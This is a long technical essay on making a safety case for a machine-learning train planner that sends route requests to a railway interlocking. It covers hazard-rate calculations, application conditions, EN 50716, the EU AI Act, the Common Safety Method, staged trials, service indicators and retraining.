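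The safety case should claim only that the data obey the signalling principles, which is what Iliasov and colleagues prove. They consider it almost hopeless to prove that trains never collide, since drivers sometimes misjudge their braking and pass red signals. The safety case also has to list deliberate exceptions to the principles. For example, some station data let trains shunt back and forth in a siding without the signaller's involvement. Where they do, the project has to either bar the planner from using that exception or move the hazard to Claim 3.

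A bypass often starts with one computer that handles both ordinary route setting and commands to bypass an axle counter. *Missing the Mark*, Gabler and Hiremath's paper on safety targets for AI on Australian railways, reports that projects often treat ordinary route setting as basic integrity because the interlocking fully protects it. A command to bypass an axle counter may need SIL 1 or SIL 2. A traffic management system can contain both functions, so the assessor needs evidence that the planner cannot send the bypass command.

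Under Claim 3, "the signaller monitors waiting trains" counts as a control only if the signaller has an alarm, a time limit and an action to take when the alarm sounds, and if someone has tested whether signallers respond in time.

Claim 4 is the hardest to keep true. In *Security/Safety Assessment with the Staircase Model*, Van Gulijk, Bearfield and Thomas (2024) warn that the spread of digital networks undermines traditional railway safety assurance and gives attackers points of entry. When the supplier wrote the interlocking's safety case, perhaps only a control panel in the same building could send it requests. A learned planner may bring connections to training computers, passenger data and weather services. The project therefore has to trace each new connection and show where it ends, rather than rely only on the old evidence of isolation.

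### How often a failure meets a conflicting request

Gabler and Hiremath describe the worry that if any automatic route-setting software keeps sending unsafe requests, the interlocking will eventually accept one by chance. One response has been to develop the software to SIL 2 and keep hardware failures that cause repeated unsafe requests below 10⁻⁶ per hour. This approach won't work for a learned planner because EN 50128, a European standard for railway software, requires source code that people can read, understand and test, and a neural network's decisions don't come from such code.

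The worry is only partly right. A healthy interlocking that refuses B1 while A1 is set will keep refusing it, however often it is requested. A random failure can cause harm in this way only if it makes the interlocking unsafe and a conflicting request then arrives before anyone detects the failure.

Let unsafe failures occur at a rate f, and let each remain undetected for T hours. Conflicting requests arrive at random, d times an hour on average. The probability that none arrives during the T hours is exp(−dT), so the probability of at least one is 1 − exp(−dT). This gives:

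```
hazard rate = f × (1 − exp(−d × T))
```

With f at 10⁻⁹ per hour and T at one hour, the results are:

| Conflicting requests per hour (d) | Share of failures that meet one | Hazard rate per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 1.0 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 0.6 | 45% | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 2 | 86% | 8.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 60 | Almost 100% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ |

The planner described earlier sends one request a minute and gets one in a hundred wrong. The second row represents this planner if every wrong request conflicts with a route already set. In the last row, every request conflicts with a route already set.

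A 200-fold increase in the planner's conflicting requests, from 0.01 to 2 an hour, raises the hazard rate 87-fold. A further increase to 60 an hour adds only 16 per cent. A poor planner can bring the hazard rate close to f but not above it, because each hazardous event in this model needs an interlocking failure first, and the planner does not cause those failures. The effect of a longer detection time is limited in the same way. If T were 24 hours, the planner in the first row would produce a rate of 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, and if nobody ever detected a failure, the rate would approach f.

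The safety case should therefore claim f, not the lower figure of 10⁻¹¹. The lower figure would depend on the planner sending no more than one conflicting request in 100 hours. That limit would become a safety requirement on a component with no safety evidence, and the planner could exceed it after its next retraining.

The claim can be too optimistic because the formula counts failures that lead to harm, and a single failure can let through more than one conflicting route. At 60 conflicting requests an hour, an interlocking that had stopped checking for conflicts could grant dozens before anyone noticed. The bound limits how often such failures happen but not how much harm each one causes, which is a good reason to stop automatic requests as soon as any monitor detects two conflicting routes set.

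The value of f also has to cover everything the refusal depends on. In Gabler and Hiremath's example, a signalling system may fail to detect a train at most 5 × 10⁻⁸ times an hour. They divide this limit equally among 70 units: eight interlocking or object controllers, 60 axle counters, a power supply and a communication system. Each unit may therefore fail at most 7.14 × 10⁻¹⁰ times an hour, which allows 5.7 × 10⁻⁹ for the eight controllers together and 4.3 × 10⁻⁸ for the axle counters. The ceiling on f for this area is the full 5 × 10⁻⁸, and a safety case that quoted only the controllers' share would understate it almost ninefold.

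### Errors outside the bound

The calculation covers random failures, which do not depend on what the planner requests, but not failures from design or data errors, because particular requests trigger those.

Suppose the row for B1 lacks the entry "A1". Nothing has broken, so no self-test will find a fault, and the interlocking grants B1 every time the planner requests it while A1 is set and track 1 is still clear. Gabler and Hiremath suggest less than one unsafe route command per 1,000 hours as an example target for an AI route setter. If a planner sent one unsafe command every 1,000 hours, and it was always this request for B1, the hazard rate would be 10⁻³ per hour, a million times f.

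The planner's quality directly affects the hazard rate from design errors, and halving the number of requests that trigger such errors would halve that rate. But a project can't rely on this, because nobody knows which requests trigger an undiscovered error. The safety case has to address design errors by showing that the logic and data have been verified, and it should keep that evidence separate from the failure-rate calculation. An assessor who sees only "10⁻⁹ per hour" may think the figure covers design errors too.

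Gabler and Hiremath propose two additional safeguards that would let a project treat the AI route setter as a non-safety system. One is a second interlocking in the traffic management system, developed to SIL 2 with different logic, which would check each request before the SIL 4 interlocking receives it. This would add little protection against random failures, since the hazard rate is already below f. It could add a great deal of protection against design errors, but only if its data come from a different source. If it used the same control table, the second interlocking would also grant B1.

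Gabler and Hiremath also describe a SIL 2 monitor that switches off automatic route setting if the interlocking refuses more than one request in 24 hours. This would not work with a normal planner. If a planner sends 1,000 requests a day and the interlocking refuses one per cent because another train has not yet cleared the track, the monitor would switch off automatic route setting within a few hours. Signallers would then have to set routes by hand, which Gabler and Hiremath acknowledge may not be the safest outcome. Monitoring refusals is useful for finding faults, but the monitor needs the reason for each refusal and a much higher limit.

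### What the planner no longer has to prove

For the hazards that the interlocking prevents, the argument can leave out three kinds of evidence that assessors usually want from a learned component:

- **Accuracy.** The bound holds however many conflicting requests the planner sends.
- **Explainability.** Nobody has to know why the planner requested B1 to know that the interlocking will refuse it.
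- **Training data.** A gap in the data can lead to bad requests, but it cannot make the interlocking grant them.

The planner still has to meet the requirements for basic integrity, and the railway will want performance tests for commercial reasons. Separation still avoids a lot of work, because the evidence it makes unnecessary is the hardest to produce for a neural network.

The evidence is still necessary wherever the planner's own behaviour controls a risk. Suppose the railway relies on the planner to keep full trains out of the tunnel on hot days. McDermid and colleagues would do two analyses. The first looks for errors in the planner's understanding of the railway, such as a wrong passenger count. The second assumes that this understanding is perfect and looks for decisions that would still be harmful, such as holding a train in the tunnel to save two minutes elsewhere.

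Both analyses produce safety requirements, which AMLAS, York's method for machine-learning components, turns into requirements on performance and robustness. Developers must then show that the training data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Data from three mild summers would not meet these criteria for the tunnel. With reinforcement learning, the requirements also affect the reward function, which would have to penalise waiting in the tunnel as well as delay.

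Testing such a requirement can take a very long time. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that an error occurs less than once in 1,000 hours requires about 3,000 hours, or roughly four months, of representative operation without an error. For a rate below 10⁻⁶ per hour, it requires three million hours, or 342 years. A simulator can produce those hours faster, but the result depends on how well the simulator represents heat, crowds and delays.

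Converting accuracy into an hourly rate is another source of error. Gabler and Hiremath consider an AI system that reads marker boards and fails with a probability of 0.001 per cent in any third of a second. They equate this with about 9.26 × 10⁻¹⁰ failures per hour, which would appear to meet SIL 4, but that figure comes from dividing by the 10,800 intervals in an hour instead of multiplying. If a board were always in view and failures were independent, the rate would be 10⁻⁵ × 10,800, or 0.108 failures per hour, which is about one every nine hours.

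For the tunnel, the entry rule described earlier is an easier solution. If the plan execution layer enforces it, the railway no longer relies on the planner to prevent the hazard, and the evidence has to cover a short piece of conventional software instead.

### Application conditions

An interlocking's safety case is valid only if its users and neighbouring systems fulfil certain duties, called application conditions. A supplier may have written these with a signaller in mind, so when a planner replaces the signaller, a condition that begins "the operator shall" may now apply to software. The project therefore has to recheck every condition and ask what would happen if the planner broke it at the worst moment.

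For the passing loop, the list could include these conditions:

| Condition | If the planner breaks it | Where the duty belongs |
|---|---|---|
| The operator finds another path if a route is unavailable | The train waits | Planner |
| Requests arrive no faster than a stated rate | The interlocking may react too late | A limit in the interlocking or in a gateway of suitable integrity |
| A train uses each track circuit at least once a day | Rust may hide the next train | A timer outside the planner that restricts the track |
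| The operator checks that the train suits the route | The train may hit the platform | A validator with its own safety evidence |
| The operator sends a train onto an occupied track only to couple it to another | Two trains may collide | Signaller, with the command removed from the planner's channel |

Only the first condition fits a planner at basic integrity without further measures. A safety case that includes the last condition cannot also classify the planner as basic integrity. If the railway can tolerate a wrong entry onto an occupied track once in ten million hours, the function that decides on that entry has a tolerable functional failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, a hundred times stricter than the limit for basic integrity.

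Designers must resolve the contradiction before the design is final. They can have the interlocking or a conventional component enforce the condition, or they can remove the function from the planner. Raising the planner to SIL 1 or 2 is possible in theory, but a learned component would then need all the evidence that the separation was meant to make unnecessary. A signaller can take on the duty only with enough time and information to perform it. On the Cambrian line, the supplier relied on signallers to check a display that could not show them the fault.

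Conditions also arise when a project moves functions out of the safety system. Traffic CS, for example, relies on the traffic management system to keep opposing trains off a single track. Chadwick and colleagues want projects to document the reasons for each such transfer from SIL 4 to basic integrity, and they expect most national safety authorities to ask for evidence that safety does not suffer. An assessor should look for these transfers first, because they create duties that no signaller has had to perform and no existing procedure covers.

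### The label "not safety-related"

Once a document calls the planner "not safety-related", people stop looking for hazards in it. Suppose the planner starts forecasting how many passengers will be on each platform, and station staff use the forecast to decide when to close the entrances. A forecast that is too low could contribute to a crush. Nobody tells the safety team about the change, because the planner is still labelled "not safety-related" and its route requests haven't changed.

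The objection is sound, so the safety case should drop the label and state what it relies on for each hazard. It can state that it relies on nothing from the planner to prevent conflicting movements, and that for long waits in the tunnel it relies on the entry rule in the plan execution layer. An output that does not appear in any of these statements has no approved use. The label also does not settle whether the law treats the planner as a safety component.

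York's SACRED method offers a way to find hazards that the label might hide. Hunter, McDermid and Burton (2024), in *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems*, designed it for autonomous systems that exist only as a concept. Applied to the planner, its seven steps would work as follows:

1. **Concept.** Describe what the planner will do at the loop, and list the hazards that any system would face there. This list is part of the operational domain model.
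2. **Hazards.** Sort them into physical ones, such as passengers climbing out in the tunnel, and digital ones, such as a closed track that is missing from the planner's data.
3. **Requirements.** Ask drivers and signallers how they deal with each hazard today, and read reports of past incidents.
4. **Classification.** Rank the hazards again using the answers. If new ones have come up, return to the second step.
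5. **Failure management.** Decide what happens if the planner misses a serious hazard, and how staff will record and analyse the failure.
6. **Design.** Check whether available technology can do what the concept requires.
7. **Safe operating concept.** Write down the limits within which the planner may act.

The method starts with where the system operates and the hazards there, so nobody can exclude a hazard by how they label a component. The third step is the most valuable for a planner, because much of what signallers prevent is not in any rule book. Hunter and colleagues also warn against relying on average performance, because a system that does well overall can still fail consistently in a rare situation.

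There is little evidence so far that SACRED finds more hazards than other methods. It was developed for front-facing cameras on a hypothetical driverless S-Bahn in Berlin, and the details of each step were left to later work. *Milestone Determination for Autonomous Railway Operation* (2025) applies one part of it, the description of a route as a series of states such as cruising and braking. A railway professional weighted each measurement for each state. In 25 simulated runs to Newcastle, the weighting raised the accuracy of predicting the next control input while cruising from 65–75 per cent to about 80 per cent. This supports analysing each route separately, but the experiment did not measure how many hazards the method finds. STPA is better suited to route requests, and a project can add SACRED's interviews and failure management to it.

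### Commercial pressure on the checker

With a learned planner, managers can see how much delay every interlocking rule causes. Suppose the planner cancels 200 routes a day near approaching trains, each cancellation takes 120 seconds, and managers learn that a 90-second timer would save 100 minutes of waiting every day. Few people noticed the timer when it was only an engineering value, but now somebody will ask to shorten it.

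In Hunter and colleagues' interviews with railway staff, a participant who trained drivers said "the issue is when people try to cut corners to save on costs". But strict rules also carry a safety risk. A union safety officer pointed out that people who cannot take the train will drive, which is more dangerous, and that the industry does not discuss this risk enough. A shorter timer can therefore be acceptable, but the planner's ability to avoid late cancellations must not be the reason for it, because the interlocking has to be safe without relying on that ability.

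One organisational reply is that the people responsible for the interlocking's rules should not report to the people responsible for the planner's punctuality targets, and should assess every relaxation of those rules as if the worst possible planner were sending the requests. A determined management could still relax the rules, but there would be a record of who accepted the risk and why.

Protection can also weaken without anyone deciding to weaken it, when each team trusts the others to catch its mistakes. The AI industry often calls any such safeguard a guardrail. The University of York's *New white paper* (2024) introduces a study that questions whether this idea is too simple and turns to safety engineering for more specific controls. In safety engineering, the equivalent is layers of protection. For each hazard, engineers list the barriers in sequence and credit a barrier only if it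 works independently of the others and has its own evidence.

Safety checks let far fewer dangerous routes through if they fail independently. Suppose the planner's mask, a plan validator and a checker each miss one dangerous route in 100. If their failures are independent, one in a million gets through. If all three use the same layout data, and an error in those data makes all three miss one dangerous route in 10,000, at least a hundred times as many get through.

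The safety case should therefore credit only the interlocking with preventing conflicting movements. The mask and the validator improve traffic flow and may also prevent accidents, but nobody has to prove that they do. Leaving them out of the safety case also means that a manager cannot cite them as a reason to weaken the interlocking.

### Interactions between sound components

A railway can be unsafe even when every component meets its own requirements, and an assessor who reads each component's safety argument separately can miss the hazard. Suppose the planner may change a train's platform until three minutes before arrival. The passenger displays update once a minute, as specified, and the footbridge is wide enough for the crowd, but slower passengers take two and a half minutes to cross it. If the planner changes the platform three minutes before arrival, just after the displays update,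 passengers will have only two minutes left when they see the change, and some will run or cross the tracks.

The people Hunter and colleagues interviewed similarly described the railway as a network of people, equipment and surroundings, with the cab as only one part. They referred to the derailment at Stonehaven in Scotland, where a train ran over debris from old earthworks. The drain in those earthworks did not meet the required standard, a fault that neither the driver nor the signalling staff could have corrected.

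York's SACE method starts with the safety of the whole system and then addresses its components. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, reissued July 2026) begins with the operating context and hazardous scenarios and turns to the learned components only later, through AMLAS. It also requires an argument about what happens when the system leaves the conditions it was designed for. In 2025, York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy combined SACE and AMLAS in a wider framework, the BIG Argument, which treats safety as a matter of people and organisations as well as technology.

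These frameworks provide a place for interactions in the argument, but they cannot show that a project team has found them all. The four claims for the passing loop have the same limit. The platform change belongs under Claim 3, but it will appear there only if someone has considered the display and the footbridge together. The team should therefore add a claim that the controls work in combination, and support it with trials in which the real planner, displays, signallers and station staff deal with disruptions together. Until those trials have taken place, the team should mark the claim with a small hollow diamond, the GSN symbol for a claim that still lacks support.

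## Obtaining approval and keeping the argument valid in service

Before a railway can switch on a learned planner, it needs a complete safety argument. It also has to assess the change by a method set by law, follow the current software standard, check whether AI legislation applies, and show in trials that the planner behaves as the argument assumes. Approval then covers only one version of the planner, and its developers will soon want to retrain it.

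### The Common Safety Method

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* sets out the Common Safety Method, the procedure for assessing the risks of a change to a railway. It applies to the organisation making the change, called the proposer, which for an AI planner is usually the infrastructure manager. Changes can be technical, operational or organisational, so introducing a planner counts even if the interlocking stays the same.

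If the proposer decides that a change has no effect on safety, it only has to document that decision. Such a decision would be hard to defend for a planner that can hold a full train in a hot tunnel. If the change does affect safety, and no national rule determines whether it is significant, the proposer uses six criteria to decide.

| Criterion | Applied to a planner at the passing loop |
|---|---|
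| Consequence of failure | The interlocking prevents a collision, but passengers could still come to harm in the tunnel or on a crowded platform |
| Novelty | High, for the railway industry and for the staff |
| Complexity | Low for one loop, high for a whole control area |
| Monitoring | Good, if the plan execution layer records every request and reply |
| Reversibility | Good, as long as enough signallers can still set routes by hand |
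| Earlier changes | The railway may recently have given each signaller a larger area |

The regulation does not weight these criteria and leaves the decision to expert judgement. For a railway's first learned planner, novelty alone is a good reason to treat the change as significant. A proposer who decides otherwise saves the cost of an independent assessment but loses the chance for an outsider to find a gap in the argument.

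When judging the consequence of failure, the proposer may count only barriers outside the system under assessment, such as the existing interlocking. If the same project introduces a new plan execution layer, that layer is part of the change and cannot be counted, so its rule for keeping trains out of the tunnel needs its own evidence.

For a significant change, the proposer defines the system, lists its hazards in a hazard record and shows that each risk is acceptable. The method allows three ways of doing this:

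- Apply a code of practice, meaning a set of written rules known to control the hazard. For conflicting movements at the loop, these are the signalling principles and standards behind the interlocking.
- Compare the planner with a reference system that has proved acceptably safe in use. Conventional automatic route setting could serve for level-crossing closures if both systems have the same earliest request time. It could not serve for platform changes if the planner makes them far more often.
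- Estimate the risk explicitly from its frequency and consequences. Suppose the planner makes five late platform changes a day, each affecting 100 passengers, and one affected passenger in 500,000 is injured. The railway would then expect an injury about every 2.7 years, and would have to decide whether that is acceptable or make late changes rarer.

The method also sets numerical limits for technical functions whose failure could lead directly to an accident. The limit is 10⁻⁹ failures per operating hour if the accident would typically kill several people, and 10⁻⁷ if it would affect very few. A planner's conflicting request does not lead directly to a collision, because the interlocking would have to fail as well. If the planner could reset an axle counter, that reasoning would no longer hold.

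An independent assessment body then examines how the proposer applied the method and whether the results are sound. It can be an outside organisation or an independent part of the proposer's organisation. The regulation requires the proposer to appoint it at the earliest appropriate stage, which for a planner means before the interface is final, while removing a command from the planner's channel is still easy. Because the planner is separate from the interlocking, signalling engineers can judge the argument about conflicting movements, but wherever the argument relies on the planner's behaviour, the assessment team needs somebody who understands machine learning.

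The railway, as proposer, uses the assessment body's safety assessment report to decide whether to accept the change, so responsibility stays with the railway. It must also make sure that its suppliers manage the risks they introduce, so the contract should forbid the planner's supplier from installing a new version without notice. Depending on the country and the equipment, the railway may also need an authorisation from the national safety authority.

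### EN 50716 and AI

In November 2023 CENELEC published EN 50716, which replaces both EN 50128 and the separate standard for software on trains. Slovakia's standards office set 30 October 2026 as the date for withdrawing its national edition of EN 50128. Gabler and Hiremath's objection that a neural network cannot meet EN 50128 therefore has to be checked against EN 50716.

EN 50128 mentioned AI as a technique for correcting faults and did not address the particular properties of learned software. EN 50716 lists "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning" among the techniques for software architecture and adds guidance on it. For basic integrity the entry is a dash, which means the standard neither recommends the technique nor advises against it. A planner at basic integrity can therefore contain learned components, but it must still meet the standard's other requirements for that level,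 including testing and change control.

The standard is more restrictive for functions with a SIL, and a draft CENELEC amendment from April 2026 explains why. Engineers normally break system requirements down into software requirements and then into components, checking each step against the one before. Nobody can trace a requirement to a particular part of a learned component. Its training data also probably do not represent every possible input, which makes it hard to show how much the tests have covered. The program that trains the learned component and the platform that runs it are conventional software, so engineers can develop both by the usual rules.

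The amendment would add no technical requirements. CENELEC considers standards for AI in safety-critical systems too immature to justify looser rules. The draft clarifies that the entry on AI concerns functions that run in service and does not apply directly to support tools or to the production of station data. A project may therefore use a language model to help draft data for an interlocking, subject to the standard's rules on tools. Under the draft, users of cloud-based tools should consider recording the versions of the models and data sets and keeping local copies, so that they can reproduce a result years later. The developers of an AI planner should do the same for its training.

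CENELEC's members had until 26 June 2026 to comment on the consultation draft, and publication is forecast for April 2027. Until then, a project can use the draft as advice but cannot claim compliance with it.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. The European Union amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), and the law firm Osborne Clarke marked the changes in the Act's text in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

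The Act lists uses of AI that are normally high-risk, including safety components in the management of road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. Rail traffic is not on the list, but a planner could still fall under the employment entry if it assigned work to drivers according to their individual behaviour or evaluated signallers' performance.

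A planner can also be high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, and the law requires a third party to assess the product. Qualifying laws include the rail interoperability directive.

Under the amended definition, a component is a safety component if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The amendment excludes systems used only for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation. Most planners fit this exclusion, but a system whose failure would endanger health and safety is still a safety component, regardless of what its supplier calls it.

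The classification therefore depends on the architecture:

| Design | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The planner sends only checked requests, and conventional software enforces the limits on tunnels, crossings and platforms | Not a safety component | Its purpose is punctuality, and its failure causes delay |
| The railway relies on the planner to keep full trains out of the tunnel | Safety component | Part of its purpose is to reduce a risk |
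| The planner can reset axle counters | Safety component | A wrong command could endanger a train |
| A learned model estimates train positions for the interlocking | Safety component | A wrong position could make a correct rule give a dangerous answer |

The result in the first row is likely. The Common Safety Method explicitly counts barriers outside the system, but the AI Act's definition does not specify whether to consider a component's failure with or without the protection around it. An authority that ignored the interlocking could conclude that a planner's conflicting requests endanger trains. This reading seems too strict because it would also cover a timetable program that has no safety function, but a court could reject that argument.

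It is also unclear whether a planner belongs to a product that a third party must assess. The interoperability directive classes trackside signalling as a structural subsystem, which a third party verifies, and traffic management as a functional subsystem. A planner supplied as a separate traffic management system may therefore fall outside the high-risk rules, even if it is a safety component. If a supplier sells the planner and the interlocking as one product, the rules are more likely to apply.

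The answer has little practical effect for now, because only a few of the Act's articles apply directly to the part of its annex that lists the rail directive. The detailed requirements on data, documentation and human oversight are not among them. Since 27 July 2026, the Commission has had to take those requirements into account when it adopts new rules under the rail directive. The amendment also postponed the classification rule for AI in products by a year, to 2 August 2028. A planner that is a safety component may therefore become subject to new requirements later, through railway law.

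The Act requires operators of ordinary AI systems to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. Oddly, a literal reading of the Act exempts operators of high-risk railway systems from this duty, because the relevant article is not among the few that apply to those systems. A railway should train its signallers whether or not the duty applies.

The amendment also lets member states permit real-world tests of high-risk AI in railway products. A state that does so must adopt a framework for them, and the supplier must agree a test plan with the responsible authority. A project team whose AI planner might count as high-risk should ask about these rules before planning trials with real trains.

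The safety case should record the classification and the design features it depends on. If a later version of the planner gains a command or takes over a limit from the plan execution layer, the lawyers will then know to review the classification.

### Britain

The AI Act does not apply to a planner that a British railway uses in Britain, but a British supplier that sells one to a railway in the EU has to comply. Britain keeps its own version of the European Commission's regulation on the Common Safety Method, so the significance test and independent assessment work in much the same way as in the EU.

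The Rail Safety and Standards Board (RSSB), the British rail industry's safety body, has built an AI Change Toolkit to help people apply the method to AI. RSSB's *Enabling the effective introduction of AI solutions into rail* describes the toolkit's three parts: open questions for defining the change, questions based on the six significance criteria for assessing it, and pointers to guidance for resolving concerns. The toolkit is a proof of concept. For now it is more useful for finding problems than for solving them, because RSSB is revising the questions and still adding the guidance.

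ORR, the rail regulator, can question a planner under existing safety rules without a special law on AI. Its follow-up of the Cambrian line failure suggests that successful trials alone would not satisfy it. A British project should therefore use its trials to support the claims about traffic and staff, and the verified interlocking to support the claim about conflicting movements.

### Five stages of trials

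A railway can introduce a planner in five stages, each exposing the planner to something the previous stage could not. The numbers in the table are examples for a small control area, and the assessor should agree the real ones before the first trial. Otherwise there will be pressure to choose limits that the planner has already met.

| Stage | Conditions for starting | Conditions for moving on |
|---|---|---|
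| 1. Replay of past traffic | A year of records, including disruptions, and matching versions of the layout data | No plan ends in a deadlock, and total delay is no worse than under the signallers |
| 2. Laboratory interlocking | Verified station data and a complete list of permitted commands | No safety property fails, the interface blocks every forbidden command, and engineers can explain every refusal |
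| 3. Silent running beside signallers | A one-way connection that cannot send requests | 30 days and at least ten disruptions without a harmful proposal |
| 4. Advice | Safety assessment report for advice, and trained signallers | Signallers reject at least 45 of 50 planted harmful proposals in a simulator, and overrides have not increased |
| 5. Automatic requests with limits | Safety assessment report for automatic requests, and a tested return to manual operation | Three months within all limits before each extension to another station or time of day |

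Replaying past traffic is difficult because the recorded train positions no longer apply once the planner makes a different decision from the signaller. Suppose the records show that an eastbound train waited at signal A for four minutes, and the planner would have let it in at once. A simulator then has to calculate what would have happened next, and the result depends on how well it models drivers, passengers and train performance. Engineers can test the simulator by giving it the signallers' actual decisions and comparing its delays with the recorded ones.

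The laboratory stage uses the real interlocking hardware and station data with simulated trains, and includes the stress tests described earlier. At this stage, testers should also switch the planner off during a disruption, restart it with outdated information about the railway and delay its messages, so that none of this is tried for the first time with passengers on board.

In silent running, the planner receives live data and records the requests it would have made. This reveals problems that clean records hide, such as a train description that arrives late or a track closure recorded only on paper. A signaller and an engineer should review every proposal that differs from what the signaller did. The difference may be an error, or the planner may have found a better solution. Silent running does not show the consequences of the planner's decisions, because the signaller still controls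 the trains. For example, the planner may propose sending two eastbound trains into the loop, but the signaller holds one back and the deadlock never occurs. The reviewers therefore have to simulate the outcome of each proposal.

Advice is the first stage that can affect a real train, so the safety assessment report has to come before it. If signallers accept nearly every proposal, the planner may be good or the signallers may have stopped checking, and the errors planted in the simulator help to distinguish the two. A railway can skip the advice stage for routine decisions if it never intends signallers to approve them.

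When the planner starts sending requests itself, it should begin at one station, in quiet hours, with an extra signaller on duty. The plan execution layer limits how often the planner may change a platform, how long it may hold a train and how many routes it may withdraw. If the planner reaches a limit, the signaller decides. If any monitor detects two conflicting routes set at the same time, automatic requests stop everywhere that uses the same interlocking software or data.

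### How far actual projects have come

The two projects closest to this design have published only early-stage results. At the German Aerospace Center, Lamm and colleagues planned to evaluate autonomous route setting theoretically, using cases derived from real accidents, and then demonstrate it in a laboratory. Their February 2025 study describes the laboratory set-up as still at the planning stage. The research project was due to run until the end of May 2026.

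Deutsche Bahn's Autopilot for Interlockings is closer to daily operation because it automates work that signallers already do. According to Digitale Schiene Deutschland, signallers have to enter the annual timetable change and every adjustment during the year by hand, in addition to making decisions during the day. The pilot was still in planning in August 2025. Its first version can take timetables from the existing dispatching system instead of the AI-based one. This order is sensible because the railway can first test the connection to the interlocking with familiar plans, then change only the planner.

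Neither project yet provides evidence of how a learned planner and the signallers working beside it behave over months of use. Early adopters will have to produce that evidence.

### What a trial without incidents can prove

Suppose the planner makes 200 proposals a day during 30 days of silent running, and reviewers find no harmful one among the 6,000. The true rate could still be above zero. If each proposal is harmful with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of seeing none in N proposals is (1 − p)ᴺ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5 per cent:

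```
(1 − p)^N = 0.05
N · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
p ≈ 3 / N          (because ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p)
```

For 6,000 proposals, the bound is 3/6,000, or one in 2,000. At 200 proposals a day, the month of perfect results is therefore compatible with a harmful proposal every ten days. To lower the bound to one in 100,000, the railway would need 300,000 proposals without a harmful one, or more than four years at this rate. If one harmful proposal appears, the bound rises to about 4.7/N.

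Three things can make even this bound too optimistic. Proposals are rarely independent, because one broken-down train may lead to 40 related changes of plan. If whole days are the independent units, 30 days without an event give an upper bound of about 10 per cent of days, or three days a month. Reviewers also miss some harmful proposals. If they recognise only 40 per cent of them, the bound of one in 2,000 becomes one in 800. Finally, the trial provides no evidence about conditions that did not occur in it, such as snow.

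Trials therefore cannot replace the interlocking. A project should instead use them to support much weaker claims, for example that signallers will have to correct the planner at most once a day.

### Indicators in service

Once the planner is sending requests, the railway needs figures that reveal a problem before anybody is hurt. It should start collecting them at least a year before the planner enters service, so that it has a baseline to show whether a figure has risen.

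| Indicator | How to count it | What an increase may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Per 1,000 requests, separately for each reason | Outdated layout data, or requests sent too early |
| Withdrawn routes | Share of granted routes withdrawn before use, with a separate count for those where a train was near | Unstable plans, or use of the interlocking beyond its tested pattern |
| Approaches to red signals | Per 1,000 train movements, trains that reach their braking point while the signal is still red | Late requests, or plans with too little margin |
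| Overrides | Per 1,000 train movements, with the cause | Deadlocks, or confusing information after a fault |
| Signaller interventions | Per 1,000 planner requests that a signaller cancels or changes, plus each switch to manual operation | Plans that ignore local needs |

The total number of refusals is of little use. If refusals because another train has the path fall from 20 to 10 per 1,000 requests, and refusals because a path is not on the permitted list rise from 0 to 5, the total falls by 5. But the new refusals may show that the planner is using the wrong version of the layout.

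Counts of rare events need a statistical limit, or staff will investigate chance variation and miss real changes. Suppose a station with 6,000 train movements a month had 0.4 overrides per 1,000 movements before the planner was introduced, or 2.4 a month on average. If overrides occur independently, the probability of five or more in a month is about 10 per cent, so such a month would occur roughly once a year even if nothing had changed. The probability of seven or more is about 1 per cent, so a month with that many deserves an investigation. The railway should still investigate the cause of every override, because a single one can kill people, as at Bad Aibling.

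A fall in interventions can mean that the plans have improved or that signallers no longer examine them. The railway can find out which by repeating the simulator test with planted errors. Managers should not set a target for the number of interventions, because signallers who know that each one counts against them may hesitate to make a necessary one.

The records should go to a separate store that neither the planner nor the staff restoring a failed service can erase. Each record should include the request, the reply and its reason, the planner's version, and the data the planner had at the time. After an incident, investigators can run the same version on the same data and see whether it makes the same decision.

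### Retraining and other changes

Developers will want to retrain the planner when the timetable changes, new trains arrive or they have a better method. If every retraining required a new safety case, the railway would either stop improving the planner or bypass the approval procedure. Separating the planner from the interlocking makes many updates simpler, because safety claims that do not rely on the planner stay the same when it is retrained.

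Regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to find out whether something that worked has stopped working, are enough for an update if it meets all of these conditions:

- The planner's inputs, outputs, commands and network connections stay the same.
- No claim in the safety case relies on the behaviour that has changed.
- The new version's pattern of requests stays within the range that the interlocking's evidence covers.
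- The area, the types of train and the limits outside the planner stay the same.

If an update fails one of them, the project has to reopen the part of the argument that it affects.

| Change | What to do |
|---|---|
| Retraining on last year's traffic | Regression tests |
| Faster solver with the same constraints | Regression tests |
| Smaller penalty for waiting in the tunnel | Regression tests if the plan execution layer enforces the tunnel rule, otherwise reopen the argument for that hazard |
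| Passenger forecasts for station staff | Reopen the argument for hazards outside the interlocking's rules |
| Permission to request track closures | Reopen the arguments about bypassing the interlocking and about protecting staff |
| New connection to a weather service | Reopen the argument that the planner cannot corrupt the interlocking |
| Another station | Verify its data and repeat the hazard analysis |
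| Later limit for platform changes | Reopen the argument for passengers on the platform |

The pattern of requests is the condition a project is most likely to overlook. Suppose a retrained planner reduces delay by 3 per cent and passes every functional test, but withdraws 200 routes a day instead of the old version's 20. A service record that covers no more than 50 withdrawals a day then no longer counts as evidence for the interlocking. The test report should therefore compare the two versions' requests as well as their delays. If a formal proof covers every sequence of requests, including cancellations, the project needs to repeat only the timing and load tests.

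Small changes can also add up. If each of ten retrainings increases approaches to red signals by 3 per cent, every comparison with the previous version looks harmless, but the total increase is 34 per cent. Each new version should therefore be compared with the version the assessor originally examined. The last of the six significance criteria serves the same purpose by requiring the proposer to consider all recent changes that nobody judged significant at the time.

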